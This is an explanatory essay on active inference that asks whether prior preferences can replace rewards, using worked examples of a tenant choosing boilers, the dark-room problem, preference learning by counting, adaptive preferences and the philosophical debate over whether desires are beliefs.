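Suppose Ana's landlord offers her a choice of two boilers at the same price. The new one keeps the flat warm every evening. The old one works four evenings in five, and the flat is cold on the fifth. Her preferences are still 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold.

If Ana considers only risk, she picks the old boiler. Its forecast matches her preferences exactly, so its risk is zero. The new boiler has a risk of ln(1/0.8), or 0.223, because it never produces cold evenings, which her preference distribution gives a probability of 0.2. If she maximises her expected log preference instead, she picks the new boiler. It scores −0.223 and the old one scores 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609) = −0.500.

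No rewards for warm and cold evenings could make a reward maximiser rank these forecasts as the risk score does. The average reward of an 80/20 mix always lies between the rewards for warmth and cold, so the mix can never beat both. The risk score, however, ranks the mix above both certain warmth (risk 0.223) and certain cold (risk 1.609). Risk depends on the whole forecast, so averaging a fixed score for each outcome cannot reproduce it.

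The full expected free energy also includes ambiguity, so the source of the randomness matters. With the old boiler, the flat itself is sometimes warm and sometimes cold. Ana can feel which it is, so the ambiguity is zero and she still picks the old boiler. Suppose instead that the old boiler kept the flat at the same middling temperature every evening, but Ana felt warm on four evenings in five and cold on the fifth, and nothing about the flat predicted which. Her forecast of what she will feel would be the same as before, but the ambiguity would be 0.500. That is worse than the new boiler's 0.223, so she would pick the new boiler.

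| How Ana scores the boilers | New boiler, always warm | Chance in the state | Chance in the observation | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk alone (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0 | 0 | The gamble, in both cases |
| Expected log preference (higher is better) | −0.223 | −0.500 | −0.500 | Certainty, in both cases |
| Probability of success (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Certainty, in both cases |
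| Expected free energy (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0 | 0.500 | The gamble if the chance is in the state, certainty if it is in the observation |

The information term explains the reversal. With the old boiler, Ana learns each evening whether the flat is warm or cold, and this information gain of 0.500 cancels the 0.500 she loses in expected log preference. In the flat with the middling temperature, she learns nothing new about the flat from her sensations, so nothing offsets the loss.

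Gottwald and Braun found the same reversal in a similar example, where one action has a certain outcome and another has random outcomes. They question why anything other than the predicted outcomes should matter to a planner. Information is useful when an agent can act on it, but Ana has already made her choice by the time she learns whether the boiler worked, so the information term rewards her for a surprise she can't use.

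Whether picking the old boiler is a mistake depends on what the 0.8 means. If Ana likes one cool evening in five, perhaps because she sleeps better, the old boiler suits her, although choosing the evening herself would be better still. But the 0.8 might come from the conversion formula and mean only that warmth is worth 1.386 more than cold. Then she has no wish for cold evenings, and the risk score has turned a weak preference for warmth into a wish for some cold. Sajid and colleagues take the first reading. They say that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an active-inference agent aims to see each outcome in proportion to its preferred probability.

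Gottwald and Braun compare active inference with an even more literal way of matching a distribution. Each time, the agent draws a goal from its preferences and then infers which action would lead to it. Ana would aim for warmth four evenings in five, and on those evenings she would pick the new boiler 56 percent of the time, since it is somewhat more likely to produce warmth. On the fifth evening she would aim for cold, which only the old boiler can provide. Overall she would pick the old boiler 56 percent of the time, the same rate the risk score gives at a precision of 1. Gottwald and Braun object that this method chooses goals by how desirable they are and ignores whether the agent can achieve them; conditioning on success takes both into account.

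Whether a prior preference is the same as a reward also depends on the version of active inference. Gottwald and Braun show that when preferences enter the model directly, instead of through a score for each policy, active inference is a special case of control as inference, with the log preference as the reward. In that version, Ana would prefer the new boiler, by 0.80 to 0.68.

### When the two provably agree

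The disagreement disappears as preferences become more extreme. If Ana gives warmth a probability of 0.99, the risk is 0.010 for the new boiler and 0.429 for the old one, so she picks the new one. The ranking changes at a probability of about 0.924, where the reward gap between warm and cold is 2.5.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves the general result. As β grows without limit, the preference distribution concentrates on the outcomes with the highest reward, so any action sequence that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several sequences bring the same reward, the agent picks the one that leaves the future most varied, which the paper describes as keeping options open. The proof assumes the agent knows how the world works. It extends to hidden states as long as the agent infers them exactly.

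For plans of more than one step, the standard algorithm can fail to maximise reward even with extreme preferences. Suppose Ana's boiler has stopped and she cares almost only about warmth. If she restarts the boiler, it shows one of two codes at random, and each code calls for a different button. The right button always brings back the heat. Her alternative is a fan heater, which warms the flat seven times in ten whatever she does next.

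The standard agent compares fixed sequences of actions. "Restart, then press the left button" and "restart, then press the right button" each work half the time, so the agent chooses the fan heater. A reward maximiser restarts the boiler, because it will see the code before it has to choose a button. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that the standard algorithm guarantees the best reward only when the agent plans a single step ahead.

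A newer algorithm, sophisticated inference, fixes this by scoring each action on the assumption that the agent will later choose well in whatever state it finds itself. In the limit of extreme preferences, this becomes backward induction, which starts with the last decision, works out the best choice in every possible situation, and then does the same for the decision before it. An agent that plans this way restarts the boiler, reads the code and presses the right button.

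Some active-inference researchers conclude that expected utility theory, the standard account of choice in economics, is a special case of their own theory. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, disputes this. One of his examples is a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and a penalty of 1 in the other. The agent has two moves, cannot leave an arm once it has entered, and can first visit a clue showing which arm holds the reward. Active-inference researchers had reported that a utility maximiser does badly because it is indifferent to the clue. Kuhn replies that a guess is worth 0 on average, while checking the clue and then collecting the reward is worth 1, so an agent that compares whole plans will check the clue first.

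In a second version of the maze, the agent can leave an arm. A lucky guess then earns 2 over the two moves, and an unlucky one earns 0, because the agent loses 1 and wins it back. Checking the clue first earns 1 for certain. Both options average 1, so a utility maximiser who values every unit equally is indifferent. Economists usually assume that each extra unit adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of the reward, guessing is worth 0.71 on average and checking is worth 1. This is ordinary risk aversion, and it produces the careful behaviour that the researchers had credited to active inference.

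Kuhn then gives a case where active inference seems less cautious. A paraglider can try for a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60 percent chance of reaching it, or a 1.5-kilometre mountain with a 40 percent chance. Failure leaves the paraglider in a chasm. The average height is 0.6 kilometres for both, and the two forecasts are equally uncertain, so active inference is indifferent. A risk-averse utility maximiser prefers the lower mountain. This counts less against active inference than it seems to, because the tie comes from using height itself as the reward. If the preferences came from the square root of height, active inference would also favour the lower mountain.

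Kuhn shows that limiting how much a utility maximiser can deliberate makes it choose as an active-inference agent does in a fully observed world. The limit caps the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after deliberation. The two agents still differ slightly when the world is only partly observed.

### Are there preferences that no value function can express?

Friston and colleagues also argue that prior beliefs can describe behaviour that rewards cannot. A value function gives each state the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. Any smooth pattern of movement can be split into a part that follows the slope of some function of the state and a part that circulates, and on their account a value function can specify only the first part. Walking, reading and handwriting all involve circulation, and Friston and colleagues say these are easy to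 specify as prior beliefs but impossible to specify as a value function.

A night watchman's route through three connected rooms shows what is right about this. He walks from A to B to C and back to A, although he could go the other way round. If he always moves to the room with the higher value, then B must be worth more than C, because he chooses B when he is in A. For the same reason, C must be worth more than A, and A more than B. No three numbers can satisfy all of these conditions.

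A reward function can easily describe the watchman if it scores moves instead of rooms, giving one point for each clockwise move and none for any other. Many reinforcement-learning problems define rewards this way. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* notes that rewards on moves can always be rewritten as rewards on states, if each new state records the previous state, the action and the present state. The watchman has a value function over these larger states, because being in B after coming from A earns a point, while being in B after coming from C does not.

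The car on the hill, from the same paper, is another counterexample. Its path loops through the space of positions and velocities, yet the car is a standard test for methods that learn value functions. Those methods use the value function to choose among the available accelerations. Gravity and momentum also affect the car's motion, so it doesn't have to follow the slope of the value function.

The watchman would also be hard to describe with the preference distributions in most active-inference models. If he prefers to see each room a third of the time, walking anticlockwise satisfies that preference as well as walking clockwise. To express which direction he prefers, a modeller has to put preferences on moves or whole sequences, or use a separate distribution for each time step. A reward function can be extended in each of these ways too.

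## Where do prior preferences come from?

So far, Ana's preference for a warm flat, 0.8 against 0.2, has been an assumption in the example. A theory that replaces rewards with prior beliefs needs to explain where those beliefs come from, especially since Friston, Adams and Montague proposed the replacement to avoid the circularity they found in reward. Active-inference researchers trace preferences to evolution, to slower-changing parts of the agent's model, and to experience.

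### What survival requires

Body temperature is the clearest case. A person whose core temperature stays far from 37 °C soon dies, so the temperatures of living people cluster tightly around that figure. If a person's model gives core temperature a bell-shaped distribution centred on 37 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, then surprise is 0.5 higher at 37.4 °C than at 37 °C, and 12.5 higher at 39 °C. Shivering, sweating and putting on a coat all reduce surprise by bringing temperature back towards 37 °C. On this account the distribution comes from natural selection, because creatures whose bodies worked towards unsurvivable temperatures left no descendants.

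*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives avoiding dehydration and low blood sugar as further examples of innate priors, and adds that experience shapes others. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), preferences are often fairly easy to define in biological work because they reflect the states in which the organism thrives.

Needs compete, however, so a single fixed distribution of preferences may not keep an animal alive. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, simulated a forager on a 6 by 6 grid that died if its hunger, thirst or oxygen crossed a limit. Drinking relieved thirst but put the forager under water, where it lost oxygen. One version had fixed preferences, while in another the preference for water grew with estimated thirst and the preference for food with estimated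 hunger. Once either need became critical, everything else carried a large penalty. On the first 11 layouts, shifting preferences raised average survival from 56 to 67 percent of an episode, though this gain could be due to chance. On 72 further layouts, they raised it by 8 percentage points, with much stronger evidence.

Grimbly and colleagues wrote the rule that turns the forager's thirst into a preference for water; it did not follow from the free energy principle. Evolution presumably gave real animals a similar rule, and biologists can check it independently by measuring how much water an animal needs.

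### Slower levels of the same model

In *What is value*, Friston and colleagues propose that each level of an agent's model sets the prior beliefs of the level below, and that higher levels change more slowly. Ana might give warmth a probability of 0.9 on evenings when she works at home and 0.4 on evenings when she goes to bed early. If she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this is a working evening, her preference for warmth is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Her preference now depends on what kind of evening she thinks it is.

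Friston and colleagues suggest that the brain works on at least three timescales: the activity of its connections, changes in their strength, and the removal of connections it no longer needs. Natural selection, which they treat as a comparison between whole models, is slower still. All of these processes serve to make observations more probable under the model, on average over time.

This explains why one person wants different things on different evenings, but not why Ana's figures are 0.9 and 0.4. A higher level might supply those too, but then we would have to explain where that level's prior beliefs come from. Eventually the explanation has to rest on something other than another prior belief, either what kept her ancestors alive or what has happened to her.

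### The dark room

If a creature works to reduce surprise at every level of its model, a quiet, dark room looks like the ideal place for it to live. The early reply to this objection was that hunger would eventually drive the creature out. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) treats the objection more thoroughly, as a conversation in which Thornton plays an information theorist, Friston a physicist and Clark a philosopher.

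Thornton presents a dilemma about where the probabilities that define surprise come from. If they are only the frequencies of raw sensations, a creature should find the least stimulating place, such as a dark room, and stay there. If they can come from any model, some model will always make the dark room surprising, so the claim that creatures reduce surprise is true by definition.

Friston replies that the objection confuses how varied a creature's sensations are with how surprising they are under its model. Suppose someone sees the same blackness every minute in a dark room, but ten equally common sights on a street. The street is more varied, with an entropy of 2.3 against zero. But if the person's model gives blackness a probability of 0.01 and each street sight 0.099, a minute in the room has a surprise of 4.6 and a minute on the street 2.3, so the person leaves the room. An animal that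 evolved in caves would expect blackness and stay.

That answers the objection as critics usually state it, but the answer depends entirely on the 0.01. Thornton illustrates this with four camera robots at a football match. All four minimise surprise and see a pink blob, but each works out its probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, one does nothing, one wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag, and one recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that selection would leave only the robot best suited to its environment. Clark doubts that an environment has a single best inhabitant, since many kinds of animal share a wood and each does well enough in its own way.

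*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) argues that the appeal to hunger also fails, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. It gets steadily worse until the person dies. Friston's solution is that people also make predictions about themselves, such as that they do not linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation could account for anything anyone did. Sun and Firestone think Friston's solution is similarly either false, because people make no such predictions, or so flexible that it is trivially true.

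In one of two replies, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues point out that expected free energy rewards information, so an agent that plans ahead will leave the room to learn about the world. This argument assumes nothing about what the agent likes. But curiosity fades as there is less to learn, and it does not distinguish good discoveries from bad ones. In a simulation by Sajid and colleagues, an agent with no preferences explored a small frozen lake containing a Frisbee and a hole. It fell into the hole about half the time, because finding the hole was as informative about the layout as finding the Frisbee. Seth and colleagues grant that their approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry.

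Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that the predictions which drive action are systematically optimistic. A starving person's body still expects adequate glucose, and that expectation makes the person look for food. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily expectation. They doubt that anyone would stay. If optimistic predictions also include seeing friends and going on hikes, they add, then what counts as optimistic depends on what the person wants, since an ascetic would be optimistic to predict a day of solitary meditation.

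Modellers therefore do have to specify the content of people's values by hand, at least outside a few bodily needs. For temperature or glucose, they can support a prior with evidence other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. They have no comparable evidence for hikes or charity, and a modeller who gives people a prior for whatever they are seen doing has only redescribed their behaviour. In reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's restatement of the objection, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* accepts that models differ between species and individuals, so researchers have to assess what each one minimises case by case. Reward theories also need a source for their content. The dark room objection weakens the claim that prior beliefs explain value while rewards only assume it, though it doesn't show that active inference is inconsistent.

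### Counting what happens

If an agent learned its own preferences, nobody would have to specify them by hand. The usual method is to keep a count for each outcome, starting at one, and add to it whenever the outcome occurs. The preferred probability of an outcome is its count divided by the sum of all the counts. Formally, the counts define a Dirichlet distribution over possible preference distributions, and these fractions are its mean. Early experiences matter most, because each new event changes the fractions more when the total is small.

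Sajid and colleagues gave this rule to agents on the frozen lake. Neither the hole nor the Frisbee had any value at the start, and an agent that reached either one stayed there for the rest of the episode. Agents came to prefer whichever of the two they kept reaching. In another version the agents also had to learn about the lake, so they explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues count an agent as successful if it learns and maintains a consistent set of behaviours, so they do not consider this a failure.

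Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, applied the rule to agents that saw images. They trained a neural network to predict the environment, froze it, and then updated only the preferences, once per episode. In a small three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls. Those that started next to a wall stayed there. The paper attributes this to fast learning about walls, the small number of possible views, and a model that predicted them well.

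In a two-dimensional version of the lake, agents settled into a small area when the map stayed the same, kept exploring when it changed every 20 steps, and went back to heading for one of two favourite places when it changed at every step. The 2021 paper accepts that learning preferences in this way removes the designer's main means of controlling an agent, and advises against using the method for autonomous vehicles.

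Counting also undermines the reply to the dark-room objection. Suppose the person whose model gives blackness a probability of 0.01 has 100 counts, one for blackness and 9.9 for each of the ten street sights. After nine minutes in the dark, blackness has a count of 10, so it is more probable than any one street sight and the room is less surprising than the street. The person leaves only if they do so before then, or if their model doesn't learn from being there.

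### How Ana learns to prefer the cold

Suppose Ana has just moved in and has no preference yet, so she starts with one count for warm and one for cold. Her heater is broken for the first 18 evenings, so the flat is warm only when the neighbours' heating is enough. That should happen on about five evenings, but it happens on only three, and the other 15 are cold. Her counts are now 4 for warm and 16 for cold, so her learned preferences are 4/20 = 0.2 and 16/20 = 0.8.

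Then a technician repairs the heater. With her new preferences, Ana's risk is 1.146 with the heater on and 0.028 with it off. At a precision of 1, she switches it on 25 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent under the preferences she had in the earlier examples.

Whether she recovers depends on how she turns scores into actions. If she chooses an action at random in these proportions, the flat is warm on 45 percent of evenings, more often than she now prefers. Her counts shift back towards warmth, but it takes about 180 more evenings on average for warm and cold to become equal. If she always takes the action with the better score, she leaves the heater off every evening. The flat is then warm on 30 percent of evenings, and her preference for warmth settles at about 0.3. It would have to exceed 0.62 before switching the heater on scored better, so the repaired heater makes no difference.

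Suppose a neighbour has the same flat and follows the same rule, but 17 of their first 18 evenings were warm and one was cold. Their preference for warmth is 18/20 = 0.9, so they heat the flat every evening, and the preference stays at about 0.9. The two tenants differ only in their early experience, and each keeps producing evidence that confirms their preference. Grimbly and colleagues found a milder form of this narrowing in their forager. With shifting preferences, it visited fewer levels of hunger and thirst and learned little about the levels it rarely visited.

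An agent can also learn preferences from someone else's experience, as Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) propose in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from an expert's demonstrations to predict what the expert tends to see next, and used its predictions as the agent's preferences. This helped most with the underpowered car on the hill, where a preference for being at the goal penalises the necessary first move away from it. Agents with that hand-written preference learned little, while agents with the expert's preferences learned the task. Learning preferences this way matched or beat a standard inverse reinforcement learning method on the two tasks where the paper compared them.

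The expert in that experiment was already good at the task, so what it usually saw next was also what it was trying to reach. People often end up in situations they weren't trying to reach. If Ana moves in and copies the neighbour, she learns to prefer warm evenings, but a neighbour who copies Ana learns to prefer cold ones, even though Ana's evenings were cold because of a broken heater.

### Wanting what one is used to

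Friston, Shiner and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference*, write that "rewards are just familiar sensory states". Moral philosophers have long worried about people who find things rewarding just because they are familiar. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described how people adjust what they want to what they can get without noticing it, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He called such preferences adaptive and argued that satisfying them is a poor guide to what is good for people or fair to them.

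The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a village without reliable clean water who seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme told them about their rights. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as being healthy and educated, as well as by whether they are satisfied.

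Ana's learned preference for cold resembles these cases, and the counting rule gives a simple mechanism for them, since someone who has rarely been well has few counts for being well. But the rule depends on how often something happens, whereas Elster's fox responds to what is out of reach. Ana would learn the same preference if the heater had worked all along and she had merely forgotten to use it. The rule also gives a low preference to anything rare, so it has trouble explaining why people long for something they have never had. Nor can counting produce the desires Elster discusses in people who want things precisely because they cannot have them.

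A more serious difference is that Elster, Sen and Nussbaum all have grounds for saying that something has gone wrong, either in how the preference arose or in the person's life. If a preference is whatever the counts have become, there are no such grounds. By Sajid and colleagues' standard, Ana in her cold flat is as successful as the neighbour, and an assistant that took her learned preference at face value would help her keep the heater off.

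### Preferences that barely learn

One reply is that some priors hardly change with experience, because the agent starts with large counts. If Ana had moved in with 800 counts for warm and 200 for cold, the 18 evenings would have changed them to 803 and 215, and her preference for warmth would have fallen only from 0.80 to 0.79. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that some predictions about the body are innate and so precise that contrary evidence hardly affects them. Other predictions become precise through habit, or because people adopt them from parents and peers. Ana's preference for cold could then count as a mistake when it conflicts with one of these stable priors.

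Sun and Firestone doubt that any suitable prediction is unrevisable. "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is a good candidate, but people give it up when they are fasting or on hunger strike, or when the water is unsafe. Adding each exception to the prediction turns it into a description of what people do. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that priors have no fixed ranking, and say that a hunger striker's ideals temporarily outweigh bodily signals. That fits the facts, but it means an innate prior can be outweighed by one learned from other people. The villagers and widows in Nussbaum's and Sen's examples did not complain even though they lacked food and health, the needs most likely to have innate priors.

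Innate priors also leave many preferences open. Ana needs to keep her body near 37 °C, but she can do that with a heater or with a thick jumper and a blanket. The same fixed expectation about her body temperature is therefore compatible with a preference of either 0.8 or 0.2 for a warm flat.

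## Are desires a kind of belief?

When Ana's preference followed her count of warm and cold evenings, it behaved like a belief because it changed with the evidence. People's desires don't usually work this way. A tenant who finds that the heater is broken should become more confident that the flat will be cold, but this gives her no reason to care less about being warm.

Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, so when it doesn't, the believer should change the belief. When the world doesn't match a desire, the person has a motive to change the world instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Propositional Attitudes* groups expecting with believing and suspecting as belief-like attitudes, and wishing and hoping with desiring.

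The Humean theory of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, holds that action needs both belief and desire. A rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that food will follow. David Lewis (1988), in *Desire as belief*, summarises the theory as the view that only desire moves us, and that we do what our beliefs suggest will serve our desires. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, add that no desire reduces to beliefs. They use "desire" broadly, to include approval and judgements of duty, so someone who visits a dull relative out of duty counts as wanting to go.

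Suppose Ana comes home in January and feels that the flat is cold. Active inference describes her wish for warmth as a prior belief, roughly "I expect to be warm". As a belief about the present, this is false, and she knows it. As a forecast for an evening without the heater, a probability of 0.8 is far too high, since the flat is warm on only three such evenings in ten. She might mean "I'm about to switch the heater on, so I'll be warm". That is a sensible forecast, with a probability of 0.9, but it depends on her having already decided to switch the heater on, so it can't explain that decision. If she just means that she wants to be warm, "expect" is the wrong word, because she could be certain of a cold night and want warmth just as much.

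### A prediction strong enough to act on

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem under the name of predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. Active inference extends this idea to action. Junker and colleagues distinguish two theories of motivation within this family, which they call optimistic and preference predictive processing. The optimistic version explains motivation with predictions alone. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of an already raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive. Similarly, an animal keeps predicting a full stomach and a warm body, and acts until it has them.

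This works only if the animal responds to the mismatch by acting rather than changing its mind. In the optimistic version, that depends on how much weight the animal gives to the prediction and to its senses. Researchers also call these weights precisions, but they differ from the precision that determines how sharply Ana chooses between plans.

Suppose Ana predicts 21 °C but senses 15 °C. Her estimate of the temperature is a weighted average of the two. If the prediction has nine times the weight of her senses, she believes the flat is at 20.4 °C. That leaves a gap of 5.4 degrees between what she believes and what she feels, which she can close by switching on the heater. If the prediction has a ninth of the weight of her senses, she believes the flat is at 15.6 °C, which is nearly right, but the gap is then only 0.6 degrees. For a given weight on her senses, a more accurate belief that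 the flat is cold therefore leaves a smaller mismatch to make her warm it.

The philosopher Andy Clark defended this approach in 2020, arguing that desires are predictions of various kinds and timescales, and that their relative precision determines how strongly they motivate us. On this view, Ana's wish for warmth is a counterfactual prediction of what she would sense if she acted. It works as a belief because it predicts the results of heating the flat, and as a desire because it leads her to bring those results about. Clark says that the theory needs only this one kind of state, and that it gives a richer account of choice than one that separates beliefs from desires.

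The difficulty is that Ana's prediction is conditional. "If I had switched the heater on, I would be warm" is true even in a cold flat, so it produces no error for her to correct. An error arises only if her brain drops the condition and predicts that she is warm now. But she also knows that she would be colder if she opened the window. Something has to give the heater prediction more weight than the window prediction, and whatever does that functions as a desire.

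### What a single state leaves out

The subtitle of Matteo Colombo's *Social motivation in computational neuroscience* (2017) states that if brains are prediction machines, the Humean theory of motivation is false. The Humean theory needs two kinds of state, belief and desire, and a brain that only makes predictions has one. By the same reasoning, evidence for the Humean theory counts against the view that brains are prediction machines. Reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory keep probabilities and values separate, and both need a value signal before an agent acts. Junker and colleagues cite Colombo to argue that the success of these frameworks in explaining behaviour gives the Humean theory some empirical support. This support is indirect because the logarithm of a preference distribution can serve as the value signal in such models.

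In *What do predictive coders want?*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2018) asks how predictions could motivate anyone. He argues that high confidence in a prediction doesn't explain why an agent would act to make it true instead of revising it. Choosing between several actions is even harder to explain without values, because the agent would need a long list of predictions about what it will do in each set of circumstances. Klein accepts that the free energy principle might avoid the motivation problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

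Suppose twelve yes-or-no facts affect whether Ana heats the flat, such as whether she has a guest, a fever or an unpaid bill. Storing a separate prediction for every combination would take 4,096 entries. If each fact adds to or subtracts from the value of heating, twelve numbers are enough. A supporter of predictive processing can also use twelve numbers, by letting each fact raise or lower the odds Ana assigns to heating the flat, but those numbers would then function as values.

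Junker and colleagues describe an argument about learning that Klein added in 2020. Like Sun and Firestone, Klein considers the prediction that one drinks when thirsty. This prediction has to give way when the water is unsafe, but it must also persist through long spells without water, or it would never make anyone drink. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't treat these two kinds of evidence so differently unless the prediction includes every exception from the start.

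Ana would face the same problem with the prediction "on cold evenings, I heat the flat". She would have to keep it through 18 evenings with a broken heater, then drop it after one letter from a gas engineer saying that the heater leaks carbon monoxide. On the Humean theory, the letter changes what she believes about the heater, and she can still want to be warm.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, see a benefit in explaining behaviour with predictions alone, because the same principles then cover brains, bacteria and birch trees. But they object that psychology loses explanations it needs. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent both that their hand is by their side and that they want it to be on the mug, and a single state can't do both. In the optimistic version of the predictions-only account, the brain gives less weight to signals from the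 hand until the movement is complete. Yet people correct a reach midway when something unexpected disturbs it, which suggests that they monitor the hand as it moves.

Clark replies that turning down sensory signals is not an ad hoc addition to the theory, since studies of Parkinson's disease have linked movement problems to disruptions of this process. Those studies are evidence that the process exists, but they don't show how people monitor a movement while turning down the signals about it. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish belief-like from desire-like information, though they doubt that the distinction could be absent at every level.

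They also give two clinical examples. People with drug addictions can feel a strong compulsion to take a substance they expect to be unrewarding, and the urge and the expectation of pleasure seem to have different mechanisms. This counts against treating belief and desire as a single state. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe have no effect, which is hard for the Humean theory to explain too. If Ana feels compelled to touch the radiator three times while believing that this won't warm the flat, her desire for warmth can't explain the touching. She would need a separate desire to touch the radiator.

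Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, defends using a single kind of state with an account of actions that an agent can put off. A bacterium's sensors drive its motor directly, so it moves without any desire. A honeybee, by contrast, can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying to find food. Krupnik treats desire as an inference that begins with the agent's feelings and ends with how much confidence to place in each possible plan. This explains why two people with the same bodily needs might act differently. However, Krupnik also relies on prior preferences over outcomes, as models that plan with expected free energy do, and those models keep preferences separate from forecasts.

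### Two distributions inside the model

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, agree that models of movement need not contain desires. They argue that models of decisions do, although the mathematics doesn't use the word. The terms of a decision model specify both what the agent wants and how strongly it wants it. If Ana's preference for warmth rose from 0.8 to 0.94, for example, she would want the same thing more strongly. They simulated an agent that left a dark room for different reasons, and they argue that active inference adds detail to everyday psychology by distinguishing a drive to seek information from a drive to seek reward.

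Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the structure of the algorithm. In the preference version, which they date to 2015, the agent keeps what it has learned about the world in A and B and its preferences in C. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, A changes until the agent correctly expects blue everywhere, while C still encodes a preference for red. In the same way, Ana could learn from a hundred cold evenings that her flat is rarely warm without the heater, while her preference for warmth stayed at 0.8. Her preference guides her choices and doesn't change when her beliefs about the flat do, so it has the functional role of a desire.

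Some active-inference researchers resist this conclusion. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* describes the theory as replacing the notion of value with that of prior belief. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, and that the word doesn't imply a direction of fit. Direction of fit depends on what the agent does with the distribution. Ana revises her forecast of 0.3 to match her evenings, but she acts to bring her evenings closer to the 0.8 she prefers.

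Another argument against the existence of desires comes from the free energy principle. Friston has described a "desert landscape" view of the mind, on which goals and rewards don't exist as such and there are only systems that predict their exchanges with the world. Junker and colleagues answer that this view follows from the principle only if the principle rules out particular mechanisms. If the principle is merely that any lasting system can be described as if it minimised free energy, it would still hold if the brain kept itself going by having desires.

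### Lewis's argument

Lewis's 1988 argument concerned a different attempt to tie desire to belief. Its target was the thesis that a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, write it as an equation:

V(A) = C(Å)

Here A is a proposition, such as "the heater is on tonight", and Å is a matching proposition, roughly "it would be good for the heater to be on tonight". V(A) is how much the person wants A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C(Å) is their credence, or degree of belief, in Å. The equation has to keep holding as the person learns new things, and Lewis showed that it can't, except in trivial cases.

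His simpler proof, from 1996, uses the fact that V(A) is an average over the ways A could come true, weighted by their probability given A. Suppose Ana thinks there is an even chance that the heater will be on tonight. She is 80 percent sure that heating would be good, both given that the heater is on and given that it is off, and she wants it to degree 0.8, so the equation holds. Then she checks her diary and sees that if the heater stays off, it will probably be because she is out, when heating would be a waste. Her credence that heating would be good, given that the heater is off, drops to 0.6, so her overall credence drops to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. But V(A) depends only on the cases where the heater is on, and she has learned nothing new about those. She still wants it to degree 0.8, so the equation fails.

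Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but propose a way to avoid its conclusion. If what counts as good depends on the person's state of mind, then Å can change with their credences and the equation can still hold. Lewis thought this made the thesis too easy to defend, because it would no longer connect desire with what is objectively good. *Desire Expectation Invariance* argues that the thesis was never anti-Humean, because people's desires could still be what moves them even if they always wanted what they believed to be good.

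Active inference doesn't equate wanting warmth with believing that warmth is good. In the optimistic version, wanting warmth is closer to believing that it will happen, or has already happened. This raises a similar problem, because Lewis also argued that learning that A is true doesn't change how much a person values A. If Ana learns that the flat is warm, her credence in warmth rises to 1. If her desire always rose with her credence, it could stay the same only if she had already been certain of warmth, so she could want only what she was already sure of. Several philosophers reject the assumption that learning A leaves its value unchanged, so this argument isn't a refutation.

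Lewis's argument does not affect the preference version, because Ana's 0.8 is neither her credence that the flat will be warm nor her credence that warmth is good. Lewis wrote that "any values can go with any credences", and Ana's preference of 0.8 alongside her forecast of 0.3 is an example. His proof also assumes that the value of a proposition lies between the values of the ways it could come true. The risk score violates this assumption when it ranks the unreliable old boiler above both certain warmth and certain cold.

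### What depends on the word

Calling Ana's preference a belief makes little difference if her model has one distribution for what she expects and another for what she prefers. She can forecast a cold flat, want a warm one and act on both, so the everyday distinction between belief and desire remains. Anyone trying to infer her values from her behaviour has to work out both her forecast and her preference. A model with only one distribution loses the distinction, because she has to give up some of her knowledge of how cold the flat is to have a motive for warming it.

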